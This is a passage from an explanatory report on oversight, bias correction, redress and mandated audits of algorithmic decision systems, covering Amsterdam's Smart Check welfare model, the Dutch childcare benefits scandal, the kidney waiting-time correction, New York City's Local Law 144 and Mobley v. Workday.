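- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

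This has to happen for every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unreviewed. In the example of 10,000 decisions, the 9,500 that nobody reviews would remain solely automated, however carefully staff examined the other 500. A British operator would have to provide the safeguards to the people affected by those 9,500 decisions, and an EU operator would need one of the three exceptions. Both could still use targeted review to find errors, but not to claim that a person had made every decision. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the regulator must also write a statutory code that courts will have to take into account.

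Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This applies even when a person makes the final decision. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that they must catch. An employer's staff could therefore have every means of disagreeing with a system and still approve each recommendation unread. In that case, Article 22 of the GDPR could still apply.

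### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Green argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms and found that they relied on oversight that most research suggests people cannot reliably provide. In his view, the rules create a false sense of security, so agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have to improve or abandon. He says the rules also shift blame from the managers and companies who chose a system to the employees who operate it.

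In one of Green's examples, a 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS in sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required warnings to accompany the scores and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that the score is pointless if it cannot change any sentence, and that if it can, the court's original worries about it still apply.

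In another example, police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", not the technology, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies that supplied the system more responsible than the officers, who had not chosen to use it.

Green wants to keep people involved in decisions. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

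He complained that none of the policies defined meaningful oversight. One reply is that the British draft now lists criteria, and that in the SCHUFA ruling the court considered how strongly a lender relies on a score in practice. Both make it harder to satisfy the law by having an employee press a button, a loophole the US privacy group EPIC had warned the British regulator about. But the British criteria cover the conditions of a review, not its results, so a trained reviewer with full authority could meet them all and still overturn none of the errors.

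The field studies are a stronger reply, since staff at Jobindex and in Allegheny County made decisions with smaller disparities than those in their systems' recommendations. Green mentions an earlier finding that Allegheny's staff overrode many of the tool's errors, but he weighs it against a larger body of discouraging research. Review can therefore work in some places, though the hospital's experience shows that an operator cannot assume it will. This supports Green's demand for evidence about each proposed process. An agency could gather that evidence through planted cases and a pilot before adopting a system.

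His claim that oversight rules encourage agencies to adopt bad systems is harder to assess. He supports it with individual cases in which officials defended systems by pointing to human oversight, but these don't show whether the officials would have rejected the systems without it. He also argues that some systems would be unjust even with perfect review, because surveillance can be unjust even when it is accurate. That objection has little force against a hospital programme meant to help the sickest patients, where people disagree about who should get a place. It matters much more for police facial recognition, which many opponents would reject even if it made no mistakes.

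## Checking a correction and repairing past harm

An operator that has retrained a model or changed its threshold usually tests the change on old records first. Amsterdam did this with a welfare model, and the correction worked on the old records but failed on live applications. Even a successful correction does nothing for the people the old system harmed, so they need a separate remedy.

### Why a repair can fail in use

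New applicants may differ from those in the records. Suppose a repaired fraud model wrongly flags 20% of people who have recently moved house and 5% of everyone else. In the old records, 40% of women and 40% of men had moved, so the model wrongly flags 11% of each. If 60% of this year's female applicants have moved, but still 40% of the men, it wrongly flags 14% of the women and 11% of the men. The unchanged model now wrongly flags women 27% more often than men.

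Once the model is in use, investigators receive different files from those caseworkers used to send them, and may judge them more strictly or more leniently. If the operator uses the investigators' verdicts to decide which flags were wrong, a change in their standards changes the measured error rates.

Operators also usually learn the outcome only for people they investigate. Suppose a system flags 100 of 1,000 applications, and investigators find serious errors in 60 of them. The operator knows that 40 flags were wrong but not how many of the other 900 applications contain serious errors. If staff check 90 of those at random and find serious errors in nine, the system has probably missed about 90 and found only 60 of some 150. This estimate is rough, and the true number missed could be anywhere from about 50 to 160. Without the random sample, the operator could not estimate the number missed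 or tell whether the system misses more errors in one group than in another.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. The investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and they published their findings in June 2025.

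The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review story republished by the Pulitzer Center.

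The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. The model used 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. The model flagged any application scoring above 0.56.

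In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

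Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. But equalising it could still leave non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong more likely to be flagged, because about 40% of non-Dutch applicants in these records had nothing to investigate, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of both groups, the chance of a flag for someone who had done nothing wrong would have been 34% for a non-Dutch applicant and 26% for a Dutch one.

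To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to investigation-worthy applications from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality, and did the reverse for the other applications. On the old data, this made the two groups' shares of wrongly flagged applicants almost equal. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

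The repair had side effects even in those tests. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap. The city did not notice because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the repaired model. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, so both of these biases had reversed since the first test. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that should be investigated.

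Accounts differ on whether caseworkers still screened applications during the pilot. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the first screening, so the city could no longer compare the model's bias with that of caseworkers. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, describes investigators checking what the model had flagged, which fits Lighthouse Reports' account better. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the evidence on caseworkers' bias comes only from before the pilot.

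Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits, so the model greatly overestimated how common such cases would be. Raising the threshold could have fixed this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. One possibility is that reweighting offset a gap in the old records that was smaller among the new applicants, which would have created a bias in the opposite direction.

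Chance may also have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be 12.2%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would produce the same relative gap only about 3% of the time.

The journalists could not check individual files because of data protection law, so they sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned counts for each group. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the journalists saw no sign that it had altered the figures.

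### The objections and the decision to stop

Welfare recipients had opposed the project well before the pilot. The city presented its plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others. "Everyone was against it," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. The city dropped some inputs, including age, in response to the council's comments, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that the model affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

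Needless investigations are hard to avoid when fraud is rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and a model catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. It would flag 24 fraudulent applications and 97 honest ones, so about four in five flagged applications would be honest. But the city was also looking for serious mistakes, which are more common than fraud.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the repair itself. Equalising results by nationality could leave the model unfair to migrant women, for example, and fixing that could leave it unfair to those in certain areas. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

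After the pilot, the project's manager wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that the pilot would end. He later said that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

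When the city stopped using the model, it protected future applicants from it but returned them to caseworkers whose decisions it had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates and would rather the city dealt with the cost of living and its own distrust of recipients.

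### A monitoring routine

Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that one can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. An operator therefore needs to keep measuring after a repair and decide beforehand which results would make it stop using the system. The limits in this table are examples for a system like Smart Check.

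| Measure, for each group | Interval | Rule set before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applications flagged | Weekly | Pause if the overall share exceeds what caseworkers used to flag |
| Applicants' characteristics, such as age and number of addresses | Monthly | Repeat the bias test if they have moved away from the training data |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged, and false positive rate where known | Monthly | Pause if one group's figure is at least 25% above another's and the gap is statistically significant |
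| Errors in a random sample of unflagged files | Quarterly | Retrain if the system misses clearly more in one group |
| Caseworkers' verdicts on a random sample, made without seeing the score | Quarterly | Withdraw after a year if the model is neither more accurate nor fairer |

The first two measures need no outcomes, so they can give a warning within weeks. In Amsterdam, the number of flags alone would have shown that the model was producing more investigations than the city wanted. Checks on unflagged files can burden people nobody suspects. The operator can reduce this burden by using documents it already holds and, as Amsterdam did before the pilot, by ensuring that the check has no consequences for the applicant.

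Monthly tests produce false alarms, just as tests of many positions do. If each test uses only that month's cases and the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Dividing the 5% by 12 lowers that chance to about 5%, but each month's gap then has to reach a *z* of about 2.87 instead of 1.96.

A short pilot may also be too small to detect a serious gap. The operator would need about 3,200 men and 3,200 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 12.2% in a single test at the 5% level. That is four times as many applicants as Amsterdam's pilot had. Testing combined groups, such as migrant women, would take even longer. The stopping rule should therefore state what happens if the evidence is inconclusive at the deadline. Otherwise, the people who built the system can always ask for more time, and officials can stop it for political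 reasons even when the results are acceptable.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam's caution came partly from a national scandal. In 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which enforces the rules on childcare benefits, adopted a "risk classification model" for them. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model had self-learning elements and flagged applicants supposedly more likely to submit inaccurate claims. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and called this discriminatory.

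Dutch staff reviewed the files with the highest scores but were not told why the model had selected them. Unlike Allegheny County's screeners, they therefore could not discount an input they considered unfair.

The authority wrongly labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their benefits and demanded large repayments. The Pulitzer Center puts the number at nearly 35,000 over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some fell into poverty, divorced or lost custody of their children.

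Journalists, members of parliament and the parents' lawyers exposed the affair. The false accusations became public in 2018 and the algorithm's role in 2019, and the government resigned in January 2021. Officials inside the tax authority had warned about the problem earlier. One of them, the lawyer Sandra Palmen, is now the state secretary in charge of compensation, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

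### Compensation in 2026

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. The Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), gives an average award of about €40,400.

| Award | Parents |
|---|---|
| Up to €30,000 | 26,532 |
| €30,001 to €60,000 | 11,704 |
| €60,001 to €90,000 | 3,574 |
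| More than €90,000 | 1,864 |

Parents receive compensation for the wrongful repayment demands, plus 25% of the amount they lost to cover material damage and €500 for every half-year their problems lasted. Everyone recognised as a victim gets at least €30,000. For example, a parent who lost €8,000 and had problems for six years would be entitled to €16,000 (€8,000 + €2,000 + €6,000) without the minimum, and so receives €30,000. According to government answers published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, about 60% of victims received the minimum, and payments totalled more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025.

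The government first did a quick check of each application and then a full assessment, in which parents could tell their story. The quick check alone would have rejected about 14,740 parents, a third of all those recognised, who qualified in the full assessment.

The process may also have paid many people who were not victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, based on seven sources and internal documents, that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation without good reason (summarised in NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). The government had recognised these parents as victims because it believed the tax authority had stopped their benefits without writing to them first. The authority had kept records of its letters, but politicians blocked the use of those records. At €30,000 or more each, these payments would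 total at least €600 million.

In July, Palmen rejected the report as incorrect and incomplete in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She wrote that the records show only that a standard letter went out, and that a parent could be a victim for several reasons at once. She refused to reassess past awards because that would delay the process and cause great distress. But she also says that nobody can determine the number without redoing every assessment, so the ministry cannot show that NRC's figure is wrong either.

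Many victims are still waiting for compensation for further damage, such as lost income or health problems. By June 2026 more than 20,000 had applied, and the government expected about 26,000. The committee that first handled these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years, so the government moved parents to two faster routes. Four in five choose the slower one, a foundation that hears their story in person. It settles about 300 claims a month but needs to settle at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 deadline, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). By October the government was expected to miss the deadline, and Palmen told parliament that a year's delay would cost about €200 million. The budget for the whole operation is approaching €12 billion.

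Money cannot restore everything families lost. The government had promised to review the files of all children removed from affected families, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the review would not happen for now.

### Recalculating kidney waiting times

The US Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating donated organs, had a narrower harm to repair. Doctors use a blood test and a formula to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. Patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant once this estimate, called eGFR, falls to 20. According to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, some versions of the formula raised the result for Black patients, which made their kidneys look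 healthier and delayed the start of their waiting time.

One widely used version multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159, so the patient's unadjusted estimate had to fall to about 17.3 before the adjusted one reached 20. If the unadjusted estimate fell by two points a year, the patient lost about 1.4 years of waiting time.

The network banned race-based formulas from July 2022, but this did not restore the waiting time that patients on the list had already lost. In December 2022, its board voted unanimously to correct their waiting times. The rule, set out in OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, gives each affected patient the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral formula.

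Hospitals had to look for the error rather than leave patients to discover it. Between 5 January 2023 and 3 January 2024, every kidney transplant programme had to check its waiting list, identify the Black patients who should have qualified sooner and apply for corrections. The network gave hospitals a data file listing their Black candidates and when each had qualified. According to UNOS's *Implementation notice*, programmes also had to notify all their listed patients before and after the check, and confirm in writing that they had finished.

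The American Kidney Fund reports that more than 21,000 people had their waiting times corrected. UNOS, which ran the transplant network, reported that after six months the median correction was 1.7 years and 506 patients with corrected times had received a transplant. A study by Khazanchi and colleagues linked the policy to about five more transplants for every 1,000 listings of Black patients, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes could have contributed to the increase.

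The repair was incomplete. Particle.news' *OPTN Lookback to Fix Race-Based Kidney Test Boosted Black Transplants*, a news aggregator's summary of the study, reports that fewer than a third of eligible Black candidates received a correction. It cites late diagnoses and differences in hospitals' ability to retrieve old laboratory results as reasons. The policy also covered only people still on the list, which excluded those who had died waiting.

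### What redress needs

To repair past harm, an operator needs records of its decisions, a way to find the people affected and a rule for restoring their position. The kidney network had most of this. It could use old blood tests to establish when a patient would have qualified, and the waiting list to find the candidates. Restoring their position required only a recalculation, and what they had lost was waiting time, which the network could give back.

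The Dutch government had to reconstruct years of contact between parents and the tax authority, and it did not trust the authority's records. It asked parents to come forward and gave great weight to their accounts. This reached people whom the records alone would have missed, but it was slow and, if NRC is right, the government paid many people who were not entitled. The government also tested how officials had treated a parent, such as whether they had stopped benefits without an individual assessment, but not whether the model would have selected the same parent without the nationality indicator.

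To be able to answer that question, an operator can keep each person's inputs, score and final decision, along with the version of the model that produced the score. After a repair, it can run the old cases through the corrected model and contact everyone whose result changes. It often does not need to know anyone's race or sex to do this, because it can rescore everybody. This matters in the EU, where the operator may already have had to delete its group data. But patients' needs change, so rescoring would not have been enough at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The hospital would also have had to offer a new assessment to patients whom the old algorithm had passed over.

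How to restore people's position depends on what they lost. A lender can invite a wrongly rejected applicant to borrow on the terms it should have offered, and a welfare office can pay the benefits it owes with interest. An employer usually cannot take a job back from the person who got it, so it might offer a rejected applicant an interview for the next suitable vacancy, or money for the lost chance.

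## Audits required by law

Amsterdam tested its welfare model because its own officials wanted to know whether it was fair, and pymetrics agreed to let researchers publish whatever they found. A company that expects bad results has less reason to audit its algorithm, because someone could use the results to sue it. Lawmakers can try to get such companies to check by requiring audits. New York City passed the first law requiring audits of commercial hiring tools in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023.

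### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

Most employers rent their tools, but the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the employer, not the developer, is responsible for the audit. The city does not approve auditors. Auditors count as independent if they do not work for the employer or the developer, had no part in building, distributing or using the tool, and have no significant financial interest in the employer or the developer.

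The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. For a tool that selects people, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If the tool only gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. One of the rule's examples is an invented employer that scores applicants for "culture fit". The auditor makes these calculations separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women.

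| Group | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 28 | 64.2% | 1.00 |
| Black | 32 | 50.0% | 0.78 |
| Two or more races | 20 | 50.0% | 0.78 |
| Asian | 24 | 41.7% | 0.65 |
| White | 40 | 37.5% | 0.58 |

Two smaller groups have ratios of 0.97. Four of the seven ratios are below 0.8, but the employer could publish them and keep using the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to act on a low one, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

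The figures do not have to cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Auditors may not infer race from names and addresses. Applicants who do not state their race are therefore left out of the calculation and appear in the summary only as a count.

### How employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" a person's judgement. Under the rule, a tool does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

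Suppose two employers rent the same CV scoring tool. The first gives the score 40% of the weight when choosing whom to interview, and experience and references 30% each. The second weights all three equally. Only the first employer needs an audit, although the tool may do the same harm at both.

Each employer makes this judgement itself, and nobody measures the weights. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' CV experiment could ignore the system, but they mostly followed its advice even when it was severely biased. An employer could sincerely describe such a process as human judgement and skip the audit.

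For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 people who work with the law, including auditors. They attribute the narrow definition to industry lobbying and report that most companies considered their tools exempt. They also point out that the definition excludes any formula whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person intended to discriminate.

Tools that search CV databases or invite people to apply are exempt too, because the law covers only employees seeking promotion and people who have applied for a specific job. A system like Jobindex's, which recommends candidates for recruiters to contact, would not need an audit in New York.

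### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to half an hour on each employer.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
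| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

An employer that publishes nothing may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law does not cover it, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a situation the researchers call *null compliance*, so these figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it represents professional jobs better than shop or warehouse work.

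Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Selective publication probably explains part of this. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. People in the industry also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Employers have a financial reason not to publish, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, while a low published ratio could become evidence in a much more expensive lawsuit.

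In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They report that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is much higher than the 2.3% of individual ratios that were low in the earlier study, partly because a full audit in the city's format has 23 ratios. If 2.3% of all ratios were low and they varied independently, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one low ratio.

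### What a published ratio leaves out

In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than it was available for. To see how much this could matter, the researchers assumed that all *x* applicants with missing data belonged to one group:

selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ group's true selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

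Suppose an employer selects 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 180 of 400 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, and does not know the race of another 100. If those 100 were all Black, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 180 ÷ 500 to 280 ÷ 500, depending on how many of them were selected, and the ratio anywhere from 0.72 to 1.12. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, and when the researchers instead divided the missing applicants among the groups in the same proportions as applicants whose group was known, the figure fell to 28%.

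Because 62% of the audits did not identify a job, readers often cannot tell which one a ratio describes. Employers may also rely on data pooled from several companies, even for dissimilar jobs, if they have contributed their own data or have never used the tool. Such pooling hid most of the adverse impact in the pymetrics data. Gerchick and colleagues found that four employers using tools from the vendor HireVue had audits that seemed to include results from the same analyses.

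The scoring rate is also a problem because it counts everyone who scores above the median, and few employers interview that many applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 510 men and 490 women score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.96. If the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and 130 of them are men, the same ratio for interviews is 0.54.

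A good ratio also does not show that a tool picks capable people. The law lets auditors use test data when they have too few real records, and the department has set no standards for producing it. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores average out the same for every group, so a tool that chose people at random would pass with nearly perfect ratios. An employer does not have to publish evidence that the score predicts performance, or explain why it chose to predict "culture fit". The hospital algorithm selected Black patients more often than white ones, so its target would have gone unnoticed under this law too.

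The ratio also doesn't show whether human reviewers corrected a disparity or created one. The rule defines the selection rate as either the share of people who move forward or the share to whom the tool assigns a classification. The first measure combines the tool's choices with the recruiters', and the second leaves the recruiters' choices out.

### Enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" after staff reviewed the period from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's complaints hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

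The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, some of which concerned the auditor's independence or the data. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so neither check covered the much larger number of employers that had published none.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells audits under the law, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violators before receiving complaints, or to study why it receives so few. One likely reason is that applicants usually learn about a tool from the employer's notice, so an employer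 that gives no notice is unlikely to face a complaint.

The department has become more active in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in a speech on AI that autumn. Such enforcement could help with employers that publish poor audits, but to find those that publish none, the department would have to make the proactive checks it declined to make.

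### Mobley v. Workday

A company that has decided no audit law covers it can still be sued, and a court can order it to hand over records. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer had turned him down.

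US employment law mainly binds employers, so Workday argued that it was not covered. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that a developer can be liable as an employer's *agent* if the employer has handed over work it would traditionally do itself, such as screening out applicants. Selling a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants would not make a company an agent. Lin allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether Workday's tools had actually done the employers' traditional work.

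In May 2025 the judge provisionally let applicants join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. Claims under California law can also proceed because the company has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age claim and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that customers choose which features to switch on and recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court could judge its role only job by job. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored,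 sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of those who joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

One of Workday's arguments is weaker than it sounds. The company points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications fail at any employer, and people join such a lawsuit because employers rejected them. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers. The plaintiffs' expert could not make that comparison because the data the plaintiffs obtained through the court contains no ages.

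The argument about individual jobs is stronger, since the pymetrics study found that disparities vary widely between positions. But accepting it would make the law hard to use, because few rejected applicants could afford to prove on their own how a vendor's model had treated everyone who applied for one job.

If the ruling on agents survives, it will fill a gap in Local Law 144. The law makes employers responsible for audits, although they often cannot inspect the model or its training data, and places no duty on the developer, who has access to both. A developer that risked liability for thousands of customers' decisions would have good reason to test each model before selling it. But the case has gone on for nearly four years, and the court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

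### The law in Europe and the US states

The EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk and will require their developers to examine training data for bias and take steps to prevent and reduce it. Developers will assess their own compliance, so the Act does not require an outside audit. These duties, along with the Act's requirements for human oversight of hiring systems, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

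The European standards bodies have also drafted a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283. Once it is final and the European Commission has accepted it, developers who follow it will be presumed to have met the legal requirements it covers. Its wording will therefore largely determine what counts as an acceptable bias test in practice.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have gone further by requiring developers and operators to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and operators to assess their systems every year. The state postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. The new law, which applies from January 2027, relies on notices, explanations and human review instead.

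California does not require audits either, but its employment rules encourage them. Since October 2025, a court that hears a discrimination claim about an automated hiring system can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the test was, and what the employer did about the results. Testing can therefore help an employer defend itself, whereas in New York the main legal effect of publishing a low ratio is to help the plaintiff. A California employer that finds a disparity and ignores it is still worse off than one that fixes it. California also requires employers to keep the system's data for four years.

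A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

### The federal retreat

While some states were adding rules, the federal government was withdrawing from the disparate impact doctrine, on which most audits of this kind depend. President Trump issued an order against disparate impact claims in April 2025, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close complaints based on them. The Justice Department's opinion and the plan to withdraw the hiring guidelines followed in 2026. The federal withdrawal also weakens Local Law 144, which relied partly on the threat of federal action to make employers care about a low ratio.

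According to the order, disparate impact law makes employers balance their workforce by race to avoid ruinous lawsuits. Suppose an employer's test predicts performance well, and 60 of 100 white applicants pass but only 45 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. Defending the test in court could be expensive. The employer could reach 0.80 by accepting three more Black applicants, but if it chose them by race, it would discriminate directly against rejected applicants with higher scores. The city of New Haven faced such pressure when white candidates did better on a promotion exam for firefighters, and it discarded the exam for fear of a disparate impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had broken the law by doing so.

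Defenders of the doctrine reply that a gap alone does not break the law, since an employer can justify its test unless a less discriminatory alternative exists. They also argue that a ban on intentional discrimination cannot cover most of the systems that auditors worry about. The hospital algorithm would probably have survived a claim that required proof of intent. The repair changed what the algorithm predicted and did not involve racial balancing.

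The case for the retreat is therefore strongest when the target is sound and the groups really differ on it, and weakest when the target is a poor proxy. An impact ratio can't distinguish these cases, because doing so requires evidence about the target and the alternatives. The statute still allows private claims, but individuals have difficulty gathering that evidence. The EEOC can demand an employer's records during an investigation, while an applicant usually has to sue before seeing them.
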